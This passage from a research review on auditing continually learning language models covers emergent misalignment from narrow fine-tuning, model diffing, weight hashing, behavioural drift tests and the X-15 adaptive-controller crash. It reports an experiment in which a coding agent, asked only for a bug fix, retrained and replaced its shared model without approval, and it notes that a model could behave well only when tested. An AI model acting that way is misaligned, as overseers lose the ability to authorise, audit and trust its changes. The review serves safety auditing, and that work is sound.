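for larger and larger steps α. Safety hardly changes at first, then collapses at a sharp edge. Averaging the remaining safety margin over 100 random directions gives a score for the size of the basin. For Qwen2.5, even training on median examples lowered the score from 78.5 to 65.5, while the attack success rate rose by fewer than four percentage points. An auditor who looked only at refusals would have missed most of that loss, and the next round of training would have started nearer the edge. The score describes random directions, though, and training does not move in random directions.

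In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found that even temporary weight updates made while a model is in use can weaken its safeguards, and that this can happen without harmful data.

### Emergent misalignment

Training can also produce harmful behaviour that appears nowhere in the training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes answers that told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity.

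*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that most of the broad misalignment disappeared in a control that presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. So the flawed code alone did not cause the effect. It seems to have also depended on what the training examples implied about the intentions of whoever was answering.

The model's answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a list of 48 questions fixed before the experiment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues had picked the eight afterwards because they drew interesting behaviour from the model. In both cases, another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment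 and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

This effect differs from eroded refusals, and tests for one can miss the other. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, gave emergently misaligned models a benchmark of harmful requests and saw no strong signal. The models gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but their handling of harmful questions had hardly changed. A developer who rechecked only refusals after each update, or tested a coding model only on code, could pass such a model.

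### How small a change is enough

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues followed up later in 2025 with what they called model organisms, meaning models deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it. They used narrower and cleaner training sets, such as bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, and they reduced the change to the weights as far as they could. A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix W by adding the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

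$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Betley and colleagues used rank 32, but Turner and colleagues found that a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause broad misalignment.

At rank 1, B is one column of numbers and A is one row. Several of these experiments use Qwen2.5-14B, which has an internal state of 5,120 numbers. For a square matrix of that width, training would set 10,240 numbers. The matrix itself has about 26 million, and the whole model has about 14 billion, so training would set less than one number per million weights in the model.

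An adapter with few trained numbers can still change a matrix a lot. The product BA alters every entry of the matrix, and in the replication by Rao and colleagues the rank-1 adapter had a scaling factor of 256. A limit on which weights may change, or on how many numbers a developer may train, therefore gives little protection unless it comes with a limit on the size of the change or on its effects.

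Turner and colleagues also reported that at one point in training the adapter's direction turned abruptly and misaligned behaviour began. If this were general, a developer could watch for the turn. Rao and colleagues tested it on the same model with the financial advice. They drew lines from the adapter's weights at step t to its weights five steps earlier and five steps later, then computed the cosine of the angle between the lines. A value of −1 means the adapter is moving in a straight line, and +1 means it has reversed. They found a spike around step 200 of the first training phase, but misalignment did not rise with it. In later phases, the cosine rose and fell whether the model was getting better or worse.

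In other experiments, how early the shift appeared depended on the measure. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints every few steps while training on insecure code. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, a 671-billion-weight model, the fine-tuned model looked no worse than its control until step 8 of 40, after training on about 1,000 examples (128 per step), and then deteriorated sharply. Nadaf examined the probabilities the model gave to prepared aligned and misaligned replies, rather than the answers it wrote. In his runs on Qwen2.5-14B, the pattern of shifts across questions was already in place by step 20 of 375.

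The two findings can both be true, although they come from different models. A harmful answer may need to become much more likely before it appears in a small sample, and a cut-off score can make a gradual change look sudden. The findings suggest that an auditor who records probabilities might see a change earlier than one who counts bad answers. But this early signal may not be specific to harmful training data. In Nadaf's experiment, the educational version of the code moved the probabilities in the same direction, and so did ordinary chat data in the first step.

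### Replications and failures to replicate

Emergent misalignment is real but much less consistent than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. For each of two random seeds, they trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. They compared how the two versions completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed them. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned on both seeds. Three more models did so on one seed, so a single training run can make a model look more or less susceptible than it is.

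Insecure code is a weak trigger in smaller models. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned on the same benchmark. That advice is closer than insecure code to the test's questions about safety and harm, so some of the misalignment is the trained behaviour itself rather than unexpected generalisation.

Nadaf's results also raise doubts about the original control at small scale. Qwen2.5-14B gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after fine-tuning on the educational version. The original study's results would suggest a higher rate after the insecure code.

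Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation between size and the severity of the effect of 0.67 for models fine-tuned on insecure code and 0.90 for those fine-tuned on medical advice. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship. Their most susceptible model, Ministral-3-14B, was much smaller than LLaMA-3.3-70B, which came second. But none of their models had more than 70 billion weights, and Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation for insecure code came mostly from models with more than 200 billion. The two results are compatible if size matters only beyond some threshold.

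Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content, with 3,202 test items on topics outside the training domain. Since some models were already bad at some of these, they expressed each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(M') - r_b(M)}{1 - r_b(M)}$$

Here r is the rate of behaviour b, M is the model before fine-tuning and M′ is the model after it. A rise from 50% to 75% gives a score of 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The adapters left a large part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture untouched, so its low score may not mean that it is robust. Ministral's high score may be partly due to a general loss of ability, since it lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests.

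The most useful finding for auditors is that the short test, made up of the eight original questions, can miss harmful changes. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to these questions but made discrimination worse by 0.18. Fine-tuning on wrong mathematics answers also scored zero on the test but raised deception by 0.31. The test does track the overall size of the effect, with a rank correlation of 0.84 across the 104 fine-tuned models, but 68% of pairs with the same score differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A developer who ran the eight questions after every update would know roughly whether something had gone badly wrong, but not what, and could miss a moderate change. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination with only one seed, so the scores for individual models are less certain than the comparison between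 tests.

The format of the training data matters as much as its topic. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as Python functions and insecure code as chat advice, keeping the content the same. Changing the format cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Given this result and the short answers that damaged refusals, a log of training topics is a poor guide to risk.

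Stopping training early and lowering the learning rate each made a large difference to misalignment in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments. In five of the seven cases in which insecure code caused misalignment, an earlier checkpoint showed no significant misalignment and had learned at least 90% of the task. OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not give access to intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o they reduced the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task.

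That is a good argument for committing to learning settings, since a developer who raised the learning rate back to the default would get a very different model from the same data. But it does not hold for all data. With medical advice, misalignment appeared on average after 38.6% of the task learning, and no checkpoint avoided it while keeping 90% of the task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow dataset and found no strong case in which a model fitted the data equally well and stayed better aligned. Stopping early is also harder to apply to a product that learns continually, because its training has no natural end. Limiting each update to eight safe steps would not keep the model safe if each update continued from where the last one stopped.

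### Functions already present at the audit

In the experiments so far, models behaved worse after fine-tuning. These experiments do not establish whether the training created new circuits or activated dormant ones.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, for instance about dangerous pathogens. To test whether it worked, researchers fine-tune the model again on a small amount of unrelated, harmless material. If the model can then give the old answers, which the new material does not contain, unlearning had only blocked access to them. Researchers have recovered apparently removed knowledge in this way. Such a model would pass an audit of its answers and fail after an ordinary update. These experiments are somewhat artificial, because the researchers suppressed the knowledge themselves and knew what to look for. They show that harmless training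 can reactivate a hidden function, but not how often models contain dormant harmful functions that nobody deliberately suppressed.

The most detailed evidence on misalignment comes from Nadaf. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he had Qwen2.5-14B read the same text twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Any difference in the model's activations (the numbers its units produce while processing text) therefore came from the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, including code, he kept the four directions in which the activations differed most. The sets of directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random directions would overlap by less than 0.001.

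Nadaf then fine-tuned models on bad advice while removing the shared directions from their activations throughout training. None of their answers were broadly misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the removal. Removing random directions instead made no difference. He also added the shared directions to the activations of the original model, which had never had harmful fine-tuning, and misaligned answers rose to 45.4% as he increased the strength.

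So fine-tuning appears to use a structure that already existed, much as the inactive-circuit case supposes. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so part of the drop to zero may only reflect failed training. The study also covers one model and has a single author. The structure is not obviously a harmful circuit either. A model needs some internal representation of the difference between a reckless speaker and a careful one to follow a novel, for example, so an auditor who treated every such representation as a warning would probably fail every capable model.

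Nadaf also tried to remove the disposition afterwards with three different edits to the weights, but none worked. In the clearest case, misaligned behaviour returned at the same threshold as without the edit, and about 97% of the structure that carried it had re-formed inside the part he had cleared. This resembles the results on unlearning and suggests that an audited checkpoint with a repaired fault deserves more suspicion than one that never had the fault.

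Some defences against emergent misalignment may also leave a dormant version behind. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work on inoculation prompting, a change to the training data that cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, though targeted prompts could still bring much of it back. Their own early stopping had a similar weakness in Qwen3-235B, whose early checkpoint behaved like the fully trained, misaligned one under adversarial prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1's early checkpoint did no worse than its control. Where the misalignment returned, a prompt reactivated it rather than later learning, and average measures of change give rare prompts little weight.

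If the structure exists before fine-tuning, its effects should be partly predictable, and Li and colleagues found that they are. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 user prompts was from the harmful training data. After fine-tuning, models gave worse answers to prompts closer to that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure slightly overstates how well the method predicts, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that worked best. The method also requires the training data, which an auditor doesn't yet have for a model that will learn from its users. The auditor could, however, repeat the calculation for each new batch of data before the developer trains on it.

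### Behaviour that comes and goes

There is much less evidence for a harmful circuit that forms and disappears between audits. One precedent is that image-recognition networks have failed suddenly after a change of task, but the nearest evidence for harmful behaviour in language models comes from Rao and colleagues, who deliberately switched misalignment on and off.

They wrote safe counterparts to the risky financial advice, which gave them 6,000 questions with one good and one bad answer each. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on these answers in three phases, ordered either bad-good-bad or good-bad-good, and tested it along the way with the eight original questions. They ran the experiment with both a rank-1 and a rank-32 adapter.

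In the first experiment, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Bad advice quickly made the model misaligned, but about 40 good examples were enough to realign it, and it then stayed aligned through a second round of bad advice. When the researchers repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again after it had recovered.

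The corrected result still shows that misaligned behaviour can appear and disappear during one model's training. An auditor who examined such a model only after good phases could see two well-behaved checkpoints and miss the misaligned behaviour between them. But the researchers deliberately alternated the data in large blocks, each of a single kind. Feedback from real users is mixed, and the experiment does not show that it would produce the same changes in behaviour.

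Rao and colleagues did not search for circuits either. A harmful circuit may have formed and then disappeared, or it may have been present throughout, with only the strength of its effect on the answers changing. None of the experiments described here follows a harmful circuit from its formation to its disappearance. This third way of escaping an audit is therefore possible in principle and has some behavioural support, but there is no direct evidence of it inside a language model.

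Difference files like Cursor's would help settle the matter, because an investigator could test the intermediate checkpoints later. Those tests would reveal a temporary fault, but they would not protect the people who used the model in the meantime.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Model diffing means comparing the internals of two versions of a model to find out what training changed. In a simple form, the researcher gives both versions the same prompts, records their activations at one layer and averages the differences:

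$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(a_{M'}(x_i) - a_M(x_i)\bigr)$$

Here a is the list of activations for prompt x, in the old model M and the new model M′, and d is a direction that summarises the shift. To test whether d causes the new behaviour, the researcher can add it to the old model and see if the behaviour appears, or remove it from the new model and see if the behaviour goes away.

A more informative version first breaks the activations into parts that people can interpret. Miles Wang and colleagues did this in 2025 with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Li and colleagues recount that Wang's team looked for features that had changed after harmful fine-tuning and found some that corresponded to misaligned characters. Changing the strength of these features changed the model's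 behaviour. Rao and colleagues add that a feature for a toxic persona predicted emergent misalignment best.

Such a comparison could help an auditor find a change that no test question covers. Zhang and colleagues compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that the shift on training prompts overlapped moderately to highly with the shift on unrelated evaluation prompts. So traces of broad misalignment may be visible even on prompts from the narrow domain.

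The main difficulty is knowing which changes are harmful. Earlier work by Soligo and colleagues suggested that models misaligned by different datasets share nearly the same internal direction, which would have made a general detector possible. Li and colleagues found this only for similar datasets. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, and removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. A detector built from known faults could therefore miss new ones, or lead a developer to a repair that makes the model worse.

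Nadaf's findings seem to suggest the opposite, since the structure he found is shared across code and advice. But he extracted it from the original model using contrasting instructions, whereas Li and colleagues extracted theirs from models after harmful training. When Nadaf compared published misaligned models, he found a very high similarity of 0.90, but those models had all learned from advice. Researchers still dispute whether misalignment from code and misalignment from advice have a common core.

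Diffing also misses a dormant harmful circuit that is present but inactive in both versions, because subtraction removes whatever they share. It can show when later learning switches the circuit on, if the auditor's prompts activate it. Until then, someone has to search the checkpoint itself to find the circuit.

The method also needs full access to both sets of weights, which a developer has but a customer doesn't, so outsiders would have to detect a change from the model's answers. Inside a company, a comparison that takes little compute could at least help to decide after every update which checkpoints deserve a full audit. Schreiber and Goldstein mention one candidate, a method by Fierro and Roger that compares the weight update with a known direction for misalignment and needs no test questions. It has detected emergent misalignment during training, but so far only in models with 7 billion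 weights.

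## An agent that retrained and replaced its own model, and how such a change can be detected

In all the experiments above, a person decided to train the model. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), a coding agent made that decision without being asked. Irregular is a security company in Tel Aviv whose evaluation methods appear in the model documentation of several leading AI labs, according to Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies*, so it has a commercial interest in the kind of risk it describes.

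### A software repair that changed the weights

The experiments used an open-weights model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. One copy powered the coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded from the same checkpoint. The application translated plain-language requests, such as adding a column to a table, into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented for the experiments. At the start, the application got every held-out test query wrong.

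The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly, without mentioning training. The agent had access to the application's code, evaluation tools, training software and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new model. It concluded that the shared model was the problem, fine-tuned it and replaced the old version. A cautious engineer might instead have added a description of kelp to the application's prompt. Later instances of the agent ran on the new weights too.

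Irregular's executive summary gives no rates, but it reports that agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when the application offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they completed the whole update less reliably. In these laboratory experiments, Irregular gave the agent everything it needed for retraining and chose a task the model could not do at first. The experiments show that an ordinary instruction can lead to a new model, but not how often this happens in real companies.

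In further experiments, an updated model absorbed sensitive information and later reproduced it without access to the source. Self-modification also removed a learned refusal. Both changes reached every service and agent that used the shared model. The lost refusal is unsurprising because harmless fine-tuning can have the same effect. But a company that fine-tunes a model on purpose knows that it should repeat its safety tests. Here the company would have asked for a bug fix and might not know that it had a new model. It would also have had no learning settings to commit to, because it had no plan to train anything.

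Irregular recommends that the operator decide whether a task allows changes to the model at all, and that someone evaluate and approve any resulting model. Training and deployment can each be legitimate parts of an engineer's work, but an agent that is allowed to do both can make a lasting change that nobody separately authorised. One simple arrangement would let the agent train a candidate model but leave its release to a person.

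Removing the training software would not be enough, because a capable model can also edit weights directly. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had repaired a known bug in a small language model this way. The Rio Times reports that Astra changed 0.016% of the weights and raised the small model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. So small an edit would probably have stayed under a cap on the number of weights that may change. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a self-editing experiment with a 27-billion-weight model, in which the researchers had switched off the training tools. They want a person to approve every model made this way.

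The Astra result warrants caution. The edited models were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and Fazl Barez, whose essay introduced CodeBot, said in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* that the ability probably came from training on earlier human-led experiments. Still, an operator who watches only for training runs could miss this kind of edit.

### What a hash or a signature proves

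Comparing hashes of the weights file detects both retraining and direct edits. An auditor records the SHA-256 hash of the audited checkpoint, and anyone with access to the server can later compute the hash of the file in use. If the hashes match, the weights have not changed. In Irregular's set-up, a server that loaded only files with approved hashes would have blocked the replacement, as long as the agent could not edit the list of approved hashes.

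The hash check applies only to the file. A match doesn't show that the server is using that file to answer customers, and the check doesn't cover the instructions or filters that the provider adds.

Customers who use a model over the internet cannot hash its weights, so they depend on an identifier, such as a model name with a date, which the provider can sign. The provider signs it by using a secret key to compute a number from the identifier, and anyone can check that number with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key issued the identifier and that nobody altered it on the way, but the provider could still sign the old name while serving new weights.

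Even an honest provider may use one name for several versions of a model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a model name that OpenAI can reassign to updated versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

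Stronger proofs of a model's identity exist, but they also have drawbacks. Richter, He and colleagues (2025) discuss two such proofs in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. Formal verification can guarantee that an answer came from a specific model, but it generally takes too much computation for the most advanced language models. A watermark, a hidden signal in the model's output, takes less computation to check, but the provider usually inserts it and could insert the same one into a different model's output.

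All these methods test whether the model is still the same, but a model that learns in use is supposed to change. Changing the last digit of one weight produces an unrelated hash, so the hash cannot distinguish a small update from a completely different model. At Cursor's maximum update rate, the hash would have changed about 437 times in a quarter, and every mismatch would have come from a legitimate update.

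The developer could sign each new hash together with the previous one, which would give investigators an ordered list of versions. If the developer had also kept the files, investigators could establish which version was running when something went wrong. They could not tell from the list whether version 437 still refused what version 1 refused. To establish how the developer had got from one version to the next, they would need a commitment to the whole training run.

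### What 13 providers publish

Outsiders often lack the information for even a simple identity check. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, reviews the public documents of seven model developers and six companies that host models. It examines whether a user or outside evaluator could connect a published safety evaluation to the system now in service. The paper calls this connection a chain of custody, like that for evidence passing from a crime scene to a court. None of the 13 providers met the full criterion.

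The documents did not consistently give a version label for the evaluated model, a label that users can see through the API for the version being served, and a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to re-evaluation or narrows earlier safety claims. For a continually learning model, that account matters most, because labels alone would show only that the model had changed since the audited checkpoint, which everyone would already expect.

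The same paper describes four small tests of deployed systems. They covered answers that steer the user towards safety without refusing, differences between services that host DeepSeek V3, differences between languages within one deployment, and repeated questions over 30 days with the randomness removed. Behaviour could vary in each of these respects, but a new system prompt, a different filter or a different route through the provider's computers could have caused the variation without any change to the weights. The public record contains too little information to tell these explanations apart.

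The review is limited to public documents, so a provider that keeps a complete internal record and shows it to a regulator could still fail.

### Detecting a change through the interface

An outsider can test whether a model's answers have changed even if the provider does not reveal which model is running. Richter and colleagues designed a test that requires only the ability to send prompts. The auditor chooses a function that scores each answer from 0 to 1, for instance on toxicity. The auditor then sends the same prompts to the baseline model and the present model and compares the two sets of scores. For a continually learning product, the auditor would need to collect the baseline answers while the audited checkpoint was still available.

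The mathematics works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of W₀ = 1. Before each new prompt or batch, a small neural network φ, trained only on earlier results, in effect bets on how the scores of M and M′ will differ. For a single prompt, the wealth changes by

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\cdot\frac{1+\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

where b and b′ are the scores of the two models' answers and ε is the tolerance, the amount of change the auditor is willing to accept. If the models score alike, φ cannot win on average, whatever it has learned. If they differ by more than ε, it can learn to win, and the wealth grows.

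The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the highest false-alarm rate the auditor will accept. With α at 0.05, the threshold is 20. Suppose φ won 10% on every prompt. The wealth would pass 20 after 32 prompts with no tolerance, and after 67 with ε at 0.05.

Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory, guarantees that if the change is within the tolerance, the probability that the betting test ever raises an alarm is at most α. This limit holds however often the auditor checks, so they can look at the result after every batch and continue for as long as necessary. An ordinary significance test with a 5% error rate will sooner or later give a false alarm if someone repeats it every day.

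Richter and colleagues tried the test on Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned away each model's safety training, saving ten checkpoints along the way, and scored answers for toxicity. With ε at 0, the test detected the change even in the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 samples. It needed fewer samples for checkpoints that had changed more, and a few hundred prompts were often enough. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in runs of up to 4,000 samples.

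A tolerance of zero would be useless for a model that is supposed to learn, because any real change in the scores would eventually set off the alarm. With a larger tolerance ε, the test becomes an anchored bound measured in outputs, and setting ε means deciding how much change is acceptable. To help with that choice, the researchers measured how far seven variants of Llama 3 had moved from the original: the original weights with different sampling settings, five versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, and an uncensored model.

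The test also detects only what its scoring function measures. A model that had memorised a password, like the one in Irregular's experiment that absorbed sensitive information, could reveal it in polite language and still be scored as completely non-toxic. A hash of the model file would at least have shown that the file had changed.

### A questionnaire with a known margin of error

Richter's test raises an alarm when the change is too large. Jerry Kaplan, an adjunct lecturer at Stanford, instead tried to measure the size of a change and to state how large a change his measurement could miss. He compares existing drift tests to an uncalibrated laboratory scale. A rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% may be due to chance. He calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent answers from each model to detect that difference 80% of the time.

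He studies a model's disposition, meaning its stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests. The questionnaire has 30 questions that test whether the model declines power or resources its task does not require, 30 that test whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark. The model gets each of the first 60 questions in six wordings. A separate language model classifies the answers, and drift is the change in the percentage of aligned answers.

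Kaplan first ran a null test, in which every model answered every question twice. Nothing had changed between the two rounds, so any difference was noise. On the questions about power and resources, which he calls the self-interest questions, the 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of 40 model configurations. The same error occurred for 1 of 40 on oversight and for none on harmful requests. That makes 3 false alarms in 120 comparisons, or 2.5%, compared with the 5% that would be normal.

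He then calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time:

$$\text{minimum detectable drift} = 2.8 \times \text{standard error}$$

The factor is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power. On self-interest, the minimum detectable change was about 3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned before answering. It was 6.5 to 11 points for the same model without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. For harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, so the part of the test closest to an ordinary safety check was also the least precise. Halving the minimum takes four times as many questions. A better classifier would not help much, because most of the noise comes from randomness in the tested models.

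To check that the test responds to real drift, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on sets of 6,000 medical questions, varying the share with subtly harmful answers (the dose). The first three rows of the table show self-interest drift in percentage points, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers. The last row shows how far Qwen's internal activations shifted along a direction associated with power-seeking, as a percentage of the shift at the full dose.

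| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Qwen, internal reading | 20 | 49 | 71 | 94 | 100 |

The most important comparison is between the first two rows: at a dose of 75%, Qwen looked unchanged when it reasoned first, but the same weights were 30 points worse with reasoning off. Reasoning for only 256 tokens removed about four-fifths of the drift at that dose. Kaplan found little sign that the model was concealing harmful plans, since less than 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer.

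An operator who switches reasoning off to save money can expose a change that the audit missed, even if the model has learned nothing new. An audit report should record the reasoning setting, and testers should try the model with reasoning on and off.

The internal reading showed the change earlier, but it also responded to harmless training. Fine-tuning on correct advice alone shifted the reading about twice as much as harmful content shifted it further. Model diffing also has difficulty separating harmful changes from harmless ones.

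Kaplan's choice of reference makes sense for isolating the effect of harmful data, but an auditor would need to compare against the audited checkpoint, which is the model before any fine-tuning. Compared with that checkpoint, training on correct medical advice cut refusals of harmful requests by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off and by 19 points in Llama. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons in advance, and the Llama result is close to the limit of what his test can detect. Both results agree with the earlier experiments on harmless data, though, and a test that counted only the effect of harmful examples would miss this damage.

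The instrument has so far been used on only two small models, in a single-author paper. Its questions also resemble test questions, and two language models gave them an average of 6 out of 7 for how test-like they seemed. Answers to the more test-like self-interest questions drifted no less than answers to the others, but a model that deliberately behaved well in tests could still defeat the method.

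The unmodified Qwen's results also differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, as much as the smallest drift the test can detect. An outsider who doesn't control the server would therefore have trouble telling a small change in the weights from a change in how the provider runs them.

When a model is updated every five hours, an auditor with more precise measurements could notice a slow decline sooner. Suppose the share of aligned answers starts at 95% and falls by 0.1% of its current value with each update, as refusals did in the Cursor example. It would be 3 percentage points below the audited checkpoint's share after about 32 updates, or just under a week.

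To catch it that early, the auditor would have to run the questionnaire often. If the auditor ran it after each of 34 updates a week, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would give an average of 1.7 false alarms a week even if nothing had changed. A betting test on the same answers could keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% for the whole series, though it might need more answers to detect the same decline.

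## The X-15's self-adjusting flight controller and the theory of slow adaptation

Control engineers built systems that adjusted themselves in use long before anyone trained a language model. The best-known failure of such a system is the crash of X-15-3, an experimental rocket plane, on 15 November 1967, which killed the pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The controller had worked well on earlier flights.

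### How the MH-96 set its own gain

NASA and the US Air Force flew three X-15s between 1959 and 1968, at up to 6.7 times the speed of sound and to altitudes of about 350,000 feet. A small movement of a control surface turns an aircraft quickly in thick air but does almost nothing in very thin air. The right gain, the factor by which a controller multiplies an error to get a correction, therefore changes during the flight. The aircraft responds sluggishly when the gain is too low and oscillates when it is too high, because each correction overshoots.

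Two of the X-15s had controllers with fixed gains. X-15-3 had the MH-96, which the firm Minneapolis Honeywell had originally developed for another spaceplane. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a conference paper from 2008, reconstruct how it worked. The controller compared how fast the aircraft was rotating with how fast it should have been rotating, multiplied the difference by the gain, and added the result to the pilot's input. A gain computer then adjusted the gain according to the sign of

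$$y = |F(\delta)| - k$$

Here δ is the controller's output, F is a filter that passes only oscillations near the frequency at which instability was likely (about one every two seconds in the reconstruction), and k is a fixed threshold. When the oscillations exceeded the threshold, the gain computer lowered the gain. Otherwise it raised the gain, so the gain stayed about as high as it could without making the aircraft unstable.

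Pilots generally rated X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft, especially during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest. The method also saved engineers from working out in advance which gain suited each altitude and speed.

The gain corresponds to a model weight that changes in use, and the filter, threshold and adjustment rule correspond to the learning procedure and its settings. The engineers knew the rule and had fixed the threshold, so they could easily have kept a commitment to these settings, but doing so would not have prevented the crash.

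### The flight of 15 November 1967

NASA (2015) traces the trouble to a source outside the controller, an experiment in the right wing pod that used a probe to measure shock waves. The probe's commercial motor contained a high-voltage component that the X-15's designers did not know about. The experiment had flown on an X-15 before without incident, but only at lower altitudes. In the thinner air higher up, electricity arced across the component and disturbed safety-critical systems.

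The disturbance began at 85,000 feet, according to Dydek and colleagues. Adams switched to backup systems, but the aircraft's heading began to drift. At its peak altitude of 266,000 feet, X-15-3 was pointing 15° to the right of its path. The drift continued until the aircraft was flying sideways, and it went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams radioed that the aircraft seemed "squirrelly", according to NASA's short history of the flight, and then that he was in a spin.

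He recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was upside down and diving at Mach 4.7. As the air thickened, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that kept the aircraft from pulling out of the dive. X-15-3 broke apart at about 65,000 feet, under forces of 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways.

The adaptive controller was only one cause of the crash. Edwards Air Force Base's photo caption *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that blamed a "non-robust adaptive controller", but the aircraft had gone into a spin before the limit cycle began, and NASA's later account lists several other failures. A critical instrument, modified for a science objective, did not show which mode it was in. Failing avionics gave Adams conflicting information. Ground staff did not tell him about faults in the aircraft's subsystems because they assumed he understood the situation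 better than they did. Together, these failures kept the team from putting the aircraft's safety ahead of the experiments.

Jeb Orr of Draper Laboratory, one of the accident's later investigators, says in the same account that the limit cycle had seemed benign when engineers considered the control system alone. It became dangerous in combination with the other faults. He also warns that engineers who relied only on simulation might have missed it. His team used an older technique, describing-function analysis, which replaces a nonlinear part of the system with an approximate gain N that depends on the size A of the oscillation. A limit cycle is possible where

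$$N(A)\,G(i\omega) = -1$$

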